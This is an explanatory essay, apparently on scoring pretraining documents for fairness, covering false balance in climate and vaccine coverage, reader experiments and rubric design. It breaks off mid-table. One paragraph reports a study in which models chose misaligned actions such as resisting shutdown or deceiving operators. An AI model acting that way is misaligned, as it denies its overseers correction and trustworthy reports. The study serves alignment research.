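# When one-sided documents deserve high fairness scores: settled science, advocacy genres and false balance

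## What does a fairness score for a document measure?

A fairness score measures how fairly a document treats views opposed to its own or, if the writer takes no side, how fairly it treats opposing views relative to each other. Developers of language models use these scores because a model first learns from a training collection, a set of documents drawn largely from the web, whose content shapes what the model later writes. These collections are too large for anyone to read in full. Four of the models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open-source language models, learned from the same 22 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). So developers write a rubric, a set of scoring instructions with levels and examples, and have a model apply it.

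The obvious fairness rubric, which gives points for covering the other side, treats every document as a debate. Many documents are one-sided, meaning they present the case for one position and give opposing views little or no favourable space. This is sometimes a fault, but a page explaining that the earth is round need not spend half its length on the claim that it is flat, and a lawyer's brief is meant to argue for the client.

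### How developers score a collection

The usual procedure is to annotate, imitate and filter. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) publicly documented this procedure at web scale, with pages scored for educational value. The developers had a large language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, serve as the annotator model and score 460,000 randomly chosen web pages from 0 to 5. The model used an additive rubric, giving points for each criterion a page met. This worked better than choosing one grade from a set of fixed descriptions.

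Next the developers trained a much smaller model, a classifier, to predict these scores from the text of a page. They trained it on 410,000 of the scores and used the other 50,000 to check it. Finally they ran the classifier over all 15 trillion tokens and kept only pages with a score of 3 or more, which left 1.3 trillion tokens. Filtering raised a test model's score on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, from 33% to 37%.

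Small classifiers are used because labeling every document with a large model is expensive. *LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of having a large model label the filtered FineWeb pages at about 46 million dollars. But a small classifier doesn't perfectly reproduce the large model's judgments. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes two classifiers trained on the same several hundred thousand labels, one sixteen times the size of the other. Their overall classification scores were similar, but they ranked documents quite differently, and the smaller one rejected valuable documents that the larger one rated highly. A fairness classifier could make similar errors that its overall score doesn't reveal. For example, it could easily learn to treat the phrase "critics argue" as a sign of fairness, though learning to tell whether critics really argue that is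 much harder.

How much a wrong score matters depends on how the developer uses it. A developer may filter out low-scoring documents, as above, or show the model high-scoring ones more often. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Essential AI, 2025) instead labelled 23.6 billion documents in twelve categories, including the type of page, and let users choose which ones to include. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) scored pages for harm, rewrote harmful ones with added context, and put a warning tag into the training text to mark harmful passages. Users can ignore a bad label, but the model can't learn from a document that a filter has removed.

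Filters also have unintended effects. The educational filter on FineWeb favoured pages on education, history and politics and left fewer on business, finance and law. Partly for this reason, some newer annotators, such as the one in *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026), rate many properties separately.

A fairness score also depends on how much of a document is scored at once. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) describes a system that rated 322 million texts on factual accuracy and two teaching qualities, and kept the 16% that passed all three thresholds. It split each document into 512-token chunks, scored each chunk separately and averaged the results. Splitting may do little harm to accuracy scores, but it would make fairness scores misleading. If an essay states its opponents' case in one section and answers it in another, each section would get its own score, and neither score would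 reflect how the whole essay treats the opposing case.

### Why the treatment of opposing views might matter to a model

Scoring documents for fairness makes sense only if models pick up attitudes from them along with facts. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled training data from three open model families and compared the documents' stances on eight policy issues with the models' own. Only about 5% of the pre-training documents were politically engaged, but the two sets of stances correlated at 0.88. A correlation over eight issues is suggestive, but it cannot show that the documents produced the models' stances.

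Causal evidence comes from an experiment on a different subject. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch and varied only the material about AI systems. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as resisting shutdown or deceiving its operators. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Synthetic documents about well-behaved AI, making up about 1% of the training text, reduced this to 9%, and a good part of the improvement remained after the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Because these documents described how an AI acts, we can only infer that a model would learn to argue fairly from fairly argued documents, but the inference seems reasonable.

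In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) gave an annotator model a written list of values and had it add short reflections to about a tenth of the training documents. The values include "presenting multiple perspectives" and "engaging seriously with opposing views". Under the accompanying guidelines, the model also considers whether a text accurately represents the state of knowledge and disagreement on its topic. These instructions are compatible on an open question, one on which informed people can reasonably disagree given the evidence, but they conflict where hardly any informed people disagree, because each added perspective makes the picture of the disagreement less accurate.

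### Four things a writer can do with an opposing view

Suppose a parent writes an essay in favour of homeschooling, and the main objection is that children taught at home spend too little time with other children. The parent has four options.

- Omit the objection. The essay gives reasons for homeschooling and stops there.
- Report it neutrally. The essay mentions that many teachers worry about contact with other children, and why, and passes no judgement.
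- Rebut it accurately. The essay states the worry in a form that those teachers would accept as theirs, then argues that clubs and sports teams meet it.
- Misrepresent it. The essay tells readers that teachers oppose homeschooling because they fear for their jobs, and answers that.

Judging a document's fairness to opposing views mostly means determining whether it misrepresents them, omits them or rebuts them accurately, and then deciding how it should have treated them. Misrepresentation is always a fault, while omission is only sometimes one. An accurate rebuttal is fair even though it rejects the view, which readers can miss if they take "fair" to mean "neutral".

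A first attempt at a rubric tends to look like this.

| Score | What the document does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Mentions no opposing view |
| 1 | Mentions that an opposing view exists |
| 2 | Gives at least one reason for the opposing view |
| 3 | Develops the opposing case with several reasons or with evidence |
| 4 | Develops the opposing case about as fully as the main case |

This simple rubric is attractive because an annotator model needs only the document, not information about whether the vaccine is safe or what judges expect of a brief. But the scale measures how much a document says about the other side. The homeschooling essay scores 0 if the parent omits the objection, and otherwise its score depends on how much room the objection gets. A writer who invents three foolish motives for the other side can score as high as one who reports three real arguments, because accuracy isn't a criterion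 at any level.

The scale also doesn't suit documents that argue nothing, such as recipes. Most documents in a training collection are of this kind, and they all score 0 on the table above. A developer who removed every document with that score would discard recipes along with propaganda. Any fairness rubric therefore needs a "not applicable" answer before the first level.

### How the simple rubric would fall on real arguments

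Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse*, collected web texts on six disputes about education, including homeschooling, prayer in schools and private versus public schools. Annotators sorted 990 comments and forum posts and found that only 524 tried to persuade readers about the topic. The rest told personal stories, asked questions or went off topic.

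The researchers then had three annotators mark the parts of the argument in 340 persuasive documents, most of them comments and forum posts. In their scheme, a "rebuttal" is an opposing view that the writer brings up, and a "refutation" is the writer's answer to it. For example, in a forum post defending public schools, the writer notes that some people think the pupils there are less educated (the rebuttal) and replies that the reverse is more likely (the refutation).

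Most of the documents (85%) considered no opposing side. Another 8% presented a rebuttal, and 4% went on to refute it. A further 4% argued for both sides and took neither overall.

On the simple rubric, then, 85% of these texts would score 0, and a filter set at even one point would remove them, which is a lot of ordinary human argument to lose. Some of those zeros look deserved, because the questions were open and the other side usually had something to say. Others look undeserved, because the average comment was a short paragraph of about 164 tokens replying to an article or another reader. The opposing view may well have appeared just above it on the page, but a scorer given only the comment would miss it. The corpus is also small, a decade old and limited to one area of policy, so the percentages should not be applied to a present-day training collection.

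Opposing views are also evidently hard to identify in running text. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, the annotators reached 0.54 on the writer's main claim but only 0.08 on rebuttals and 0.17 on refutations. The problem is somewhat smaller for a fairness score than these figures suggest, because the annotators had to agree on exactly where each passage began and ended, which scoring a whole document doesn't require. In 48% of cases the writer never stated the main claim outright, so a reader had to work out the writer's position before knowing which views opposed it.

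Habernal and Gurevych also point out that a writer can often make the same argument in two forms. "Some say homeschooled children are lonely, but they join clubs" contains a rebuttal and a refutation, while "Homeschooled children join clubs" contains only a reason. Both give the same support for homeschooling, but only the first earns points under the simple rubric. This is defensible if readers benefit from hearing the objection, but it means a writer can gain points by rephrasing.

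### Six test documents

Six invented documents make the trouble easier to see.

1. A health explainer tells parents that the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, does not cause autism.
2. A news report on whether humans are causing global warming gives a climate scientist and a contrarian equal space.
3. An op-ed, clearly labelled as opinion, argues for a carbon tax and ignores the objections to it.
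4. An appeal brief cites an earlier decision that hurts the client and distinguishes it, that is, argues that the facts of the two cases differ too much for that decision to apply.
5. A campaign page on a contested policy poses as a neutral list of facts and omits the main study that points the other way.
6. A scientist's essay argues against a consensus in the field and states that consensus accurately.

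The simple rubric scores the climate report above the vaccine explainer, when the order should be reversed. Both deal with a settled claim, meaning one that the evidence gives informed people no reasonable grounds to dispute. The explainer gets a little credit for mentioning the idea it denies, and could get more only by arguing for a link that the evidence does not support. The climate report scores at the top of the scale because it presents the two positions as comparably supported when they are not, which is false balance. A filter with a threshold in the middle of the scale would keep the report and discard the explainer.

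It also underrates the brief. The lawyer has told the court about the decision that hurts the client's case and has dealt with it openly. But the brief cannot score at the upper levels because it does not develop the opponent's case, which is the job of the opponent's lawyer.

The op-ed ties with the campaign page for the lowest score. Perhaps it should lose some points for not mentioning objections, but it hardly deserves the same score as the campaign page, because readers know from the op-ed's label that one person is making a case, while the campaign page carries no such warning. The campaign page's low score is about right, but adding one line saying that some researchers disagree would raise it, even though the contrary study would still be missing.

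The scientist's essay scores fairly well, as it should on this count. But it would have scored just as well if the scientist had described the consensus incorrectly at the same length.

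## How can giving both sides equal space mislead a reader?

The second test document, the news report on global warming, could mislead readers even if every sentence in it is true. It accurately reports that a climate scientist said humans are causing the warming and that a contrarian denied it. But it gives them equal space, so a reader who knows nothing else about the subject will probably conclude that experts are divided. Researchers have studied this most closely by counting such articles in climate coverage and by running experiments to measure how the articles affect readers.

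### Newspapers on the cause of global warming

In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) searched four leading US newspapers (the Wall Street Journal, the Los Angeles Times, the New York Times and the Washington Post) for news stories from 1988 to 2002 that mentioned global warming. They found 3,543 and sampled 636. They left out editorials, op-eds and letters, whose writers aren't expected to balance opposing views. Of the sampled stories, 340 dealt with whether humans contribute to the warming, and they sorted these into four categories.

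| How the story treated the cause of the warming | Share of the 340 stories |
|---|---|
| Presented only the case for a human contribution | 5.88% |
| Presented both sides, but emphasised a human contribution | 35.29% |
| Gave both sides roughly equal attention | 52.65% |
| Presented both sides, but emphasised doubts about a human contribution | 6.18% |

A typical balanced story, from the Los Angeles Times in 1992, reported that some scientists believe carbon dioxide is leading to dangerous overheating, while skeptics see no evidence of warming beyond natural variation. Boykoff and Boykoff compared the stories with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. They judged the second category in the table to be closest to the science. By that standard, a story could quote skeptics and still be accurate if it made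 clear which view the evidence supported. Under the simple rubric from the previous section, the third category would get the top score instead.

In 1988 and 1989 most stories emphasised the human contribution to climate change. Balanced coverage replaced this emphasis from 1990, when the issue became more political and a small group of skeptical spokespeople began to appear in the news. Some of the later skepticism was organised. In 1998 someone leaked a draft plan in which industry opponents of climate action proposed to recruit sympathetic scientists and train them in public relations. They would have measured the plan's success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. A norm of balance makes such a campaign easier, because its sponsors need only a few quotable dissenters to get half the space in a story.

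One weakness of the study is that it applies much the same standard to fifteen years of stories, although the IPCC grew more confident during that time. A balanced story from 1990 was less clearly wrong than one from 2002.

Other researchers kept citing the 2004 paper as evidence about current coverage, so McAllister, Daly and colleagues updated the count in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* (2021). They coded 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 outlets in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Of these, 2,194 took no discernible view on the causes of climate change. Among the other 2,662, 90% portrayed humans as the main cause, about 6% balanced the scientific consensus against contrarian views, and about 4% denied the human cause or played it down. They concluded that it was time to stop saying that balanced coverage still dominates.

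The figures behind the fall from 53% to 6% aren't directly comparable. The later sample includes letters and editorials, and it leaves out the Wall Street Journal and the Los Angeles Times. The coders also counted an article as accurate if it merely took the human cause of warming for granted. One of their examples, a 2009 New York Times report on a senator's plans for a bill to limit emissions, doesn't discuss the causes of warming. Rules like these raise the share of accurate articles, but they can hardly explain the whole change.

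The average also hides large differences between outlets. Accuracy was about 71% in Canada's National Post and in Australia's Daily and Sunday Telegraph, and 73% in Britain's Daily Mail and Mail on Sunday, all conservative papers. It was 95% in the Guardian and 97% in the Toronto Star. The evidence that the conservative papers were less accurate is fairly weak, since the difference was significant only at the 90% level and the Australian figure rests on 52 articles. In the National Post, 20% of the articles denied or minimised the human cause and only 9% were balanced, and the Daily Mail's figures were similar. Most of the inaccurate articles in both papers therefore argued for the wrong side, and a rubric that penalised only false balance would miss them.

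Two people coded each article independently, and their agreement was high, at 0.81, whereas agreement among Habernal and Gurevych's annotators on rebuttals was barely above chance. Sorting whole articles is easier, but the coders also had an advantage that an annotator model scoring arbitrary web pages lacks, because their codebook named the claim in advance and specified which answer was correct.

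### Why another measure gives a gloomier picture

Rachel Wetts, a sociologist at Brown University, concluded in 2020 that journalists were still providing false balance on climate change, but she had counted which press releases newspapers cited rather than cases of false balance. *A tale of three studies on climate coverage* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2020) describes how Wetts collected nearly 1,800 press releases about climate change that businesses, government bodies and advocacy groups had issued between 1985 and 2014. She then used plagiarism-detection software to find which ones the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and USA Today had cited.

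Courthouse News' *Opponents of Climate Action Get More News Coverage Than Supporters, Study Finds* reports that newspapers cited about 14% of the press releases from opponents of climate action and 7% of those from supporters. Wetts found no meaningful improvement in the later years, and the conservative Wall Street Journal did not account for the gap. The Independent's *Climate deniers get twice the news coverage of pro-climate messages, study finds* reports that newspapers also cited around 16% of releases from business coalitions and trade associations, compared with about 9% of those from other organisations.

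Opponents' releases were more likely to be cited, but they made up only about a tenth of all releases. If supporters issued all the others, opponents' releases were about 18% of those the papers cited, which is more than their share of releases but far from equal space.

Wetts also used a different baseline from McAllister and colleagues, who compared articles with the state of the science. She compared citations with the number of press releases on each side, which reflects how many organisations want publicity and has little to do with the evidence. Her categories also concern climate action, so a trade association that objects to a carbon tax counts as an opponent even if it accepts the established climate science.

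Citing someone also doesn't mean endorsing them. McAllister and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Michael Brüggemann and Sven Engesser, who found that journalists were moving away from plain balance and towards quoting contrarians in order to dismiss them. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists* compares individual climate scientists and contrarians in 2,256 articles from six US and British outlets. Journalists quoted scientists more often than contrarians on the science, but most of the adversarial quotations went to contrarians. Counting how often each camp appears would miss this difference.

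The two conclusions are therefore compatible. If an article described global warming as man-made and then quoted an industry group's press release against a carbon tax, McAllister and colleagues would code it as accurate, and Wetts would count it as a citation for opponents of action. Her results are good evidence that opponents of climate action, and large businesses, had easier access to the newspapers, but weaker evidence of false balance, because her method doesn't measure whether an article presented a settled claim as open.

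More recent papers describe false balance in health news. *Analyzing natural herd immunity media discourse* examines coverage in the United Kingdom and the United States of the proposal to let COVID-19 spread until enough people were immune. The coverage showed most academics and health officials rejecting the idea, but it gave so much attention to a small group of prominent scientists that the policy looked at least scientifically respectable. *Newspaper Coverage of COVID-19 Vaccination Requirement for Organ Transplant* reports false balance between the medical case for requiring vaccination and objections based on personal belief or misinformation. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a 2026 review, examines coverage of a US government announcement in September 2025 that linked the painkiller to autism. It criticizes journalists for presenting the president's warnings and scientists' rebuttals as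 equally valid.

These diagnoses are harder to assess than the one about the cause of global warming. Herd immunity and the transplant requirement are policies, so judging them takes values as well as facts, and the subtitle of the paracetamol review includes the phrase "clinical uncertainty". Each case may well involve a settled factual claim, but a scorer would have to identify it before calling the coverage falsely balanced.

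### How a reported dispute becomes a doubt

In 2018 a local BBC radio station invited the Green Party campaigner Rupert Read to debate the question "Is climate change real?" with Philip Foster, who denies that it is. Read refused, and a virologist took his place. Terzian (2025), in *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance*, uses this broadcast to work out how false balance affects an audience. She builds on the philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey, who in 2022 described a fallacy they call bothsiderism. She reconstructs the reasoning as follows.

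1. A source presents a claim as a matter of dispute. The radio station did this by holding a debate and by opening it with a yes-or-no question, which suggests that the answer is still open.
2. The listener accepts that there is a real controversy.
3. The listener infers that, since there are reasons on both sides, it is wiser not to take a position yet.

Suspending judgment when experts disagree is often sensible. Terzian imagines finding an unsigned painting among a late grandmother's belongings and taking it to two art historians. One says that it is by a famous artist and the other says that it isn't. Someone who knows little about art, and has no reason to trust one expert more than the other, should leave the question open. But suppose a newspaper reports such a disagreement without mentioning that one of the experts used a method that nearly all art historians reject. A reader who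 reasons the same way will reach the wrong conclusion and have no way of noticing.

Philosophers call this kind of evidence "higher-order" because it is evidence about the evidence. A listener who can't assess climate data can still draw conclusions from a respected broadcaster's decision to air a debate. Terzian thinks these conclusions are misleading, because the invitation suggests that Foster is a credible source and the debate suggests that the scientific evidence hasn't settled the question. She doesn't claim that listeners infer an even split, but thinking that the question is still open is enough to do the harm.

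Readers also assume that reporters have a reason for what they report. Two contradictory statements about the climate can't both be true, so an outlet that reports both without comment leaves its readers to guess why. One natural guess is that experts are still divided. The editor may instead have meant to show that the contrarian is unreliable, but only readers who already know the science will understand it that way.

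Terzian doubts that a good rebuttal would solve the problem, drawing on an argument by the philosopher Neil Levy. The other guest can show that Foster's evidence doesn't support his claim, but no argument about the climate changes the fact that the BBC thought Foster worth inviting. The host could tell listeners that Foster is not competent to speak on the subject, but that would be strange after inviting him and could damage their trust in a source they need. Terzian concludes that people who fall for false balance are sometimes responding rationally to the evidence they have. She puts most of the blame on the outlet, which could have foreseen the result.

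False balance also occurs in political reporting. Terzian cites a study by Hughes and colleagues of how the BBC covered the Conservatives' claim, during the 2019 British election campaign, that they were building 40 new hospitals. Public documents showed that they weren't. The BBC said so plainly on its fact-checking page, but its main television news reported the claim and then the Labour leader's rebuttal, so viewers learned only that two politicians disagreed.

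If this account is right, false balance should do more damage in a respected source than on an obscure blog, because appearing on an obscure blog adds little credibility to a view. The same format is harmless on an open question, where suspending judgement is reasonable. One alternative question that Terzian suggests for the broadcast is which measures governments should prioritise against climate change. A debate on that question could have given two guests equal time without misleading anybody. A scorer that looks only at how much space each side gets would give that debate and the original one the same score.

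### What happened to readers in experiments

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four news articles. One gave claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one gave only claims against it, one gave only claims for it, and one covered an unrelated topic. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided. Statistically, the belief that experts were divided accounted for the loss of certainty, which fits Terzian's account.

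In *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013), the same researchers repeated the design with 320 undergraduates. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines are safe and less likely to say they would vaccinate their future children. Students' stated intentions are very different from parents' actual decisions, but the result suggests that false balance can affect more than people's impressions of what experts think.

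The psychologist Derek Koehler pointed out that such experiments are limited because the articles differ a good deal in content and participants have nothing else to go on. Someone who knows only two opposing claims has some reason to be less certain. The earlier results were also mixed. In one study he reviews, a disagreeing expert had no reliable effect on how certain the science seemed. In another, conflicting articles increased uncertainty about one scientific issue and reduced it about a second.

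Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, gave all participants an exact count of the experts on each side. In the first set of experiments, the experts were film critics. Participants estimated the overall review scores of ten unnamed films, five that critics agreed were good and five that divided them. Everyone saw a table showing how many positive, mixed and negative reviews each film had received. Some participants also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, both labelled as such. A rational reader should have given the excerpts very little weight, since the table already summarised all the reviews.

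Even so, participants who read the excerpts distinguished less sharply between the good films and the mediocre ones. The effect was small in two experiments, at 0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations, but reached 0.59 in a third, in which participants had to rate each excerpt before estimating the film's score. So the distortion may be larger when people pay attention to the quotations, as readers of a news story probably do.

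Koehler then ran a study on economics, with 393 participants in the final sample. Each participant read one statement and saw what percentage of a panel of leading economists agreed with it, disagreed or were uncertain. The panel was nearly unanimous on two of the four statements. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. The panel was divided on the other two statements, which were about robots and the minimum wage. In half of the conditions, participants also saw a comment from one economist on each side.

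Participants who read the comments perceived less agreement among the economists on the near-unanimous statements, and were less inclined to say that the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. The comments had little effect on perceived agreement for the divided statements. Both effects were modest. The comments accounted for about 3% of the variation in perceived agreement left unexplained by the study's other factors, and about 2% of that variation in the policy answers. They had no significant effect on one of the three separate measures of agreement, a prediction of how 20 more economists would answer.

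It isn't clear why two short comments outweigh an exact tally. Koehler suggests that people may fail to allow for how a journalist picked the quotations, that two opposing comments may nudge people towards thinking the experts are evenly split, or that conflict simply makes people feel uncertain. His experiments don't show which explanation is right. They also measured what people believed about the experts, in fields where few participants would have held strong views, so the size of the effect could be quite different for vaccines or climate change.

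Megan Imundo and David Rapp (2021) ran three experiments on how presenting both sides affects readers' views of climate change. Reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of the scientific consensus, even when the consensus view appeared alongside it, and regardless of the contrarian's expertise. This suggests that readers can't be relied on to discount the less expert source. According to Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change*, participants who saw both sides also seemed less likely to think climate change was worth worrying about.

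### Does stating the consensus repair the damage?

Telling readers where most experts stand helps, but it doesn't seem to undo all of the damage. When Imundo and Rapp added such a "weight-of-evidence" statement after the opposing views, participants gave the contrarian view less weight. *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016), an experiment by another group, likewise found that describing the balance of expert opinion reduced some of the uncertainty that conflicting claims had created.

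Koehler's participants all saw the exact consensus figures, but the opposing comments still blurred their view of the consensus. This is consistent with Imundo and Rapp's results. Stating the consensus seems to help readers of a falsely balanced text, but adding one quotation from each side still seems to leave readers worse off than if they had seen only the consensus figures.

The wording and presentation of a statement about expert agreement also matter. Koehler cites an experiment by Katherine Kortenkamp and Bianca Basten in which a vague statement that one of the experts held a minority view removed only part of the effect. He also cites an experiment on vaccines and autism in which figures about expert agreement worked better next to a photograph of scientists who represented the majority. Warning readers about false balance beforehand can also help. *Neutralizing misinformation through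 inoculation* reports an experiment in which some participants were first shown an account of how the tobacco industry had used false balance to confuse the public. They then read a mock news article in which contrarian scientists replied to mainstream ones about the climate, and the warning reduced the article's influence.

This suggests that a document quoting both sides should score higher if it states clearly which side the evidence supports. But a single sentence about the consensus may not keep readers from being misled if the other side gets a lot of space. These experiments all tested human readers, so they don't show how such documents affect a model that learns from them.

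### Has the campaign against balance gone too far?

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who writes about climate policy, thinks the attack on balance has damaged climate journalism. The phrase "balance as bias" began as a complaint that climate skeptics received too much attention, but in his view it gradually came to cover any opinion outside the narrative that a group of academics and journalists preferred. Experts legitimately disagree, and that is how science progresses, but he says climate reporting now typically contains no differences of opinion. However, in earlier work with Max Boykoff, one of the two researchers behind the 2004 study, and Ursula Rick, he found that twenty years of reporting on sea-level rise matched the scientific literature well.

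Pielke's evidence for the recent decline is a study by Marie-Elodie Perga and colleagues, who looked at which of the 51,230 peer-reviewed climate papers published in 2020 reached the news. Only about 2% received more than 20 mentions. Among the 100 natural-science papers with the most coverage, 56% reported the rate or size of climate change across a continent or the globe, compared with 4% in a random sample. Journalists largely passed over economics, engineering, energy and the social sciences, the fields that study how to respond to climate change. Pielke adds that four of the five most covered papers prominently used RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions.

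This is good evidence of a skewed choice of topics. It doesn't show that reporters left out dissenting experts when they covered a paper, and it can't show that the campaign against balance caused the skew. Pielke lists other likely causes, including shrinking newsroom budgets and a shift from reporting to opinion. At least until 2014, when her data end, Wetts's figures also fit poorly with Pielke's claim that the campaign was "wildly successful" at removing certain voices.

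Whether Pielke is right depends on which claim is in dispute. On whether humans are causing global warming, the studies in this section support the critics of balance, and he offers no evidence that the question is still open. Contrarian views on it hadn't disappeared from newspapers either, as about one in ten of the relevant articles that McAllister and colleagues coded was still balanced or dismissive. But the coders looked only at the cause of the warming, so the finding of 90% accuracy doesn't show how well newspapers covered disagreement on other questions, such as how plausible a high-emissions scenario is or how much climate change contributed to a particular heatwave.

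Pielke has a strong case on policy, and the best example comes from the 2004 study itself. Boykoff and Boykoff also coded how newspapers covered what should be done about global warming. Of the 367 relevant stories, 78.20% gave roughly equal attention to courses of action that ranged from cautious to urgent and from voluntary to mandatory. The researchers counted this as bias too, because they said the scientific community agreed that immediate and mandatory action was needed. *Boykoff revisited* (2008), a post on the blog Inkstain, accepts the finding about the cause of the warming but objects that the paper confuses scientific findings with judgments about what ought to be done.

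That objection seems right. Scientists can establish how much warming to expect, and economists can largely agree that a carbon tax is a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules, as the panel in Koehler's experiment did. But experts can agree on these factual claims without settling whether a country should adopt the tax, which also depends on who would pay, what else the money could pay for and how much people today owe to people in the future. So a news report that gives equal space to two views on a carbon tax may be fair, even though giving equal space to two views on the cause of global warming would be false balance. A rubric that marked the whole subject of climate change as settled would repeat the mistake in the 2004 study's second measure.

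## What standard should replace equal treatment?

Equal space suits some questions and misleads on others, so the obvious alternative is to treat each view according to how well supported it is. The scorer would then have to decide which views are well supported, and many people would say that scoring fairness shouldn't involve such judgments, just as a referee doesn't need to know which team is better.

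### Can a scorer judge fairness without judging who is right?

Suppose a journalist writes two 600-word articles, one on whether a higher minimum wage causes job losses and the other on whether the MMR vaccine causes autism. Each opens with its question, gives 250 words to a researcher who thinks the answer is yes and 250 to one who disagrees, and ends by saying that the debate continues. Economists do disagree about the minimum wage, as the panel in Koehler's experiment did.

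A scorer that uses only form, such as the length, order and tone of each side's case, has to give both articles the same score. But the article on the minimum wage is fair, and the one on vaccines is falsely balanced. Any score they share is therefore too high for the vaccine article, too low for the minimum wage article, or both. A larger model or more training data wouldn't help, because the articles don't differ in form.

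The same swap works on one-sided articles. An article that says only that a higher minimum wage eliminates no jobs leaves out other views its readers need, whereas one that says only that the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism leaves out nothing they need.

This argument applies only when a scorer decides how much weight a document should give each view, which requires knowing the evidence. A scorer can identify insults from the text alone. To catch a misrepresentation, it must know what the other side thinks, but not whether the other side is correct. It can tell that the homeschooling parent has invented the teachers' motives without having any opinion on homeschooling.

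The best reason to avoid even that judgement is that scorers have biases too. In *The Table of Media Bias Elements*, Menzner and Leidner (2026) recommend examining how a text persuades and setting aside which position it takes. They cite a 2018 survey in which about 40% of respondents called the BBC biased but disagreed about the direction. Among left-wing respondents, 41% thought it leaned right and 9% left, while among right-wing respondents, 50% thought it leaned left and 14% right. An annotator model with its own leanings could similarly mark down texts that oppose those leanings across an entire training collection.

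Menzner and Leidner sorted biased sentences into 38 types, including loaded words, straw men and personal attacks. They apply these types whatever cause a text supports. For example, campaigns for polio vaccination have often relied on emotional appeals, and the researchers count these as bias even though hardly anyone objects to ending polio. They require that a reader be able to identify each type from a single sentence or paragraph, without consulting other sources, so they have a type for claims without evidence but none for false claims.

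However, one of their 38 types is false balance, which they define as presenting opposing views as equally credible despite a clear consensus or evidence on one side. Nobody can apply that definition without knowing which side the evidence supports. Their example is a passage that calls it OK to conclude that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii, and also OK for others to keep questioning it. This is a fault only because the evidence shows he was born there. Another type, normalwashing, means avoiding an accurate but contentious description, and a reader can't spot it without knowing that the description is accurate.

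False balance accounted for only about 2% of the 155 biased sentences in which the study counted types of bias. This figure is probably a poor measure of how common false balance is, since false balance usually comes from how a whole article divides its space, and the study deliberately excluded article-level bias.

*MABPD* (2026) has the same difficulty. It describes a system of several AI agents that look for bias in text, and its list of bias categories includes false balance, defined in much the same way. But the system gives no weight to a charge of bias unless an agent can support it with evidence from the text. An agent can quote an article to show that it treats two researchers as equals, but would need evidence from outside the article to show that they aren't.

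A scorer that judges only form and rewards balance routinely gets settled questions wrong, always in favour of the weaker side. A scorer that also considers the state of the evidence goes wrong only when it misjudges that evidence, but its mistakes may follow a political pattern and be harder to notice. It therefore makes sense to judge by form where form is enough, as it is for most of Menzner and Leidner's types, and to use knowledge of the evidence only where it is not.

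### Could a separate accuracy score do this job?

A developer could score fairness without regard to content and use a separate accuracy score to assess truth. Some annotators already rate many properties separately. Under this approach, the article on vaccines would score well for fairness and badly for accuracy, and a filter on accuracy would remove it.

As with the report on global warming, every sentence in the article may be true, so a scorer that checks it sentence by sentence will find nothing wrong. To judge the overall impression instead, the scorer would have to know that the evidence is lopsided and notice that the article hides this, but the developer wanted to keep that judgement out of the fairness score.

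By contrast, the vaccine explainer from the six test documents would score well on accuracy but badly on form-only fairness, so a developer who required high scores on both would discard it. To keep it, the developer would have to identify which questions are settled and ignore the fairness score on those.

The evaluation in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) depends on this sorting because it applies different standards to different kinds of conflict between sources. If the conflict comes from misinformation, for example, it checks the model's answer against the correct one. In summarisation tasks, it measures how evenly the model draws on the sources. It estimates each source's contribution to the summary using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, then calculates how unequal the contributions are using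 the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. Evenness is a reasonable goal in these tasks because the paper specifies that the sources are all equally valid, but web documents don't come with such a label.

Separate records are still useful. If an annotator model notes how a document treats opposing views and, separately, how strong the evidence is, a person checking a strange score can see which judgement went wrong.

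The annotator also needn't be an expert on every subject. Fairbank (2025), in *Should Science Journalists Know Science?*, asks what journalists would have needed to cover the vaccine scare properly. She rejects three possible standards: being a scientist, being scientifically literate, and knowing the scientific facts about the subject. In her view, competent science journalists have checked the facts they report.

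Her account of the scare shows why checking might have been enough. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study that suggested a link between the vaccine and autism. Researchers paid it little attention, because they already agreed that vaccines were safe and the study gave no convincing reason to think otherwise. By 2005, journalists in Britain and the United States were nevertheless presenting the link as a matter of legitimate scientific debate, based mostly on Wakefield's claims and the testimony of worried parents. They could have found out that scientists weren't having this debate even if they couldn't judge the science themselves. Similarly, a scorer only has to find out whether scientists have already resolved a dispute.

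### How should a document present views with unequal support?

The philosopher Mikkel Gerken gives the most careful answer. In *How to balance Balanced Reporting and Reliable Reporting* (2019), he starts from two conflicting ideals of science journalism and revises both until they are compatible. He ends up with four principles, each of which applies "whenever feasible".

| Principle | What science reporters should do |
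|---|---|
| Balanced Reporting | Report opposing hypotheses without favouring any of them |
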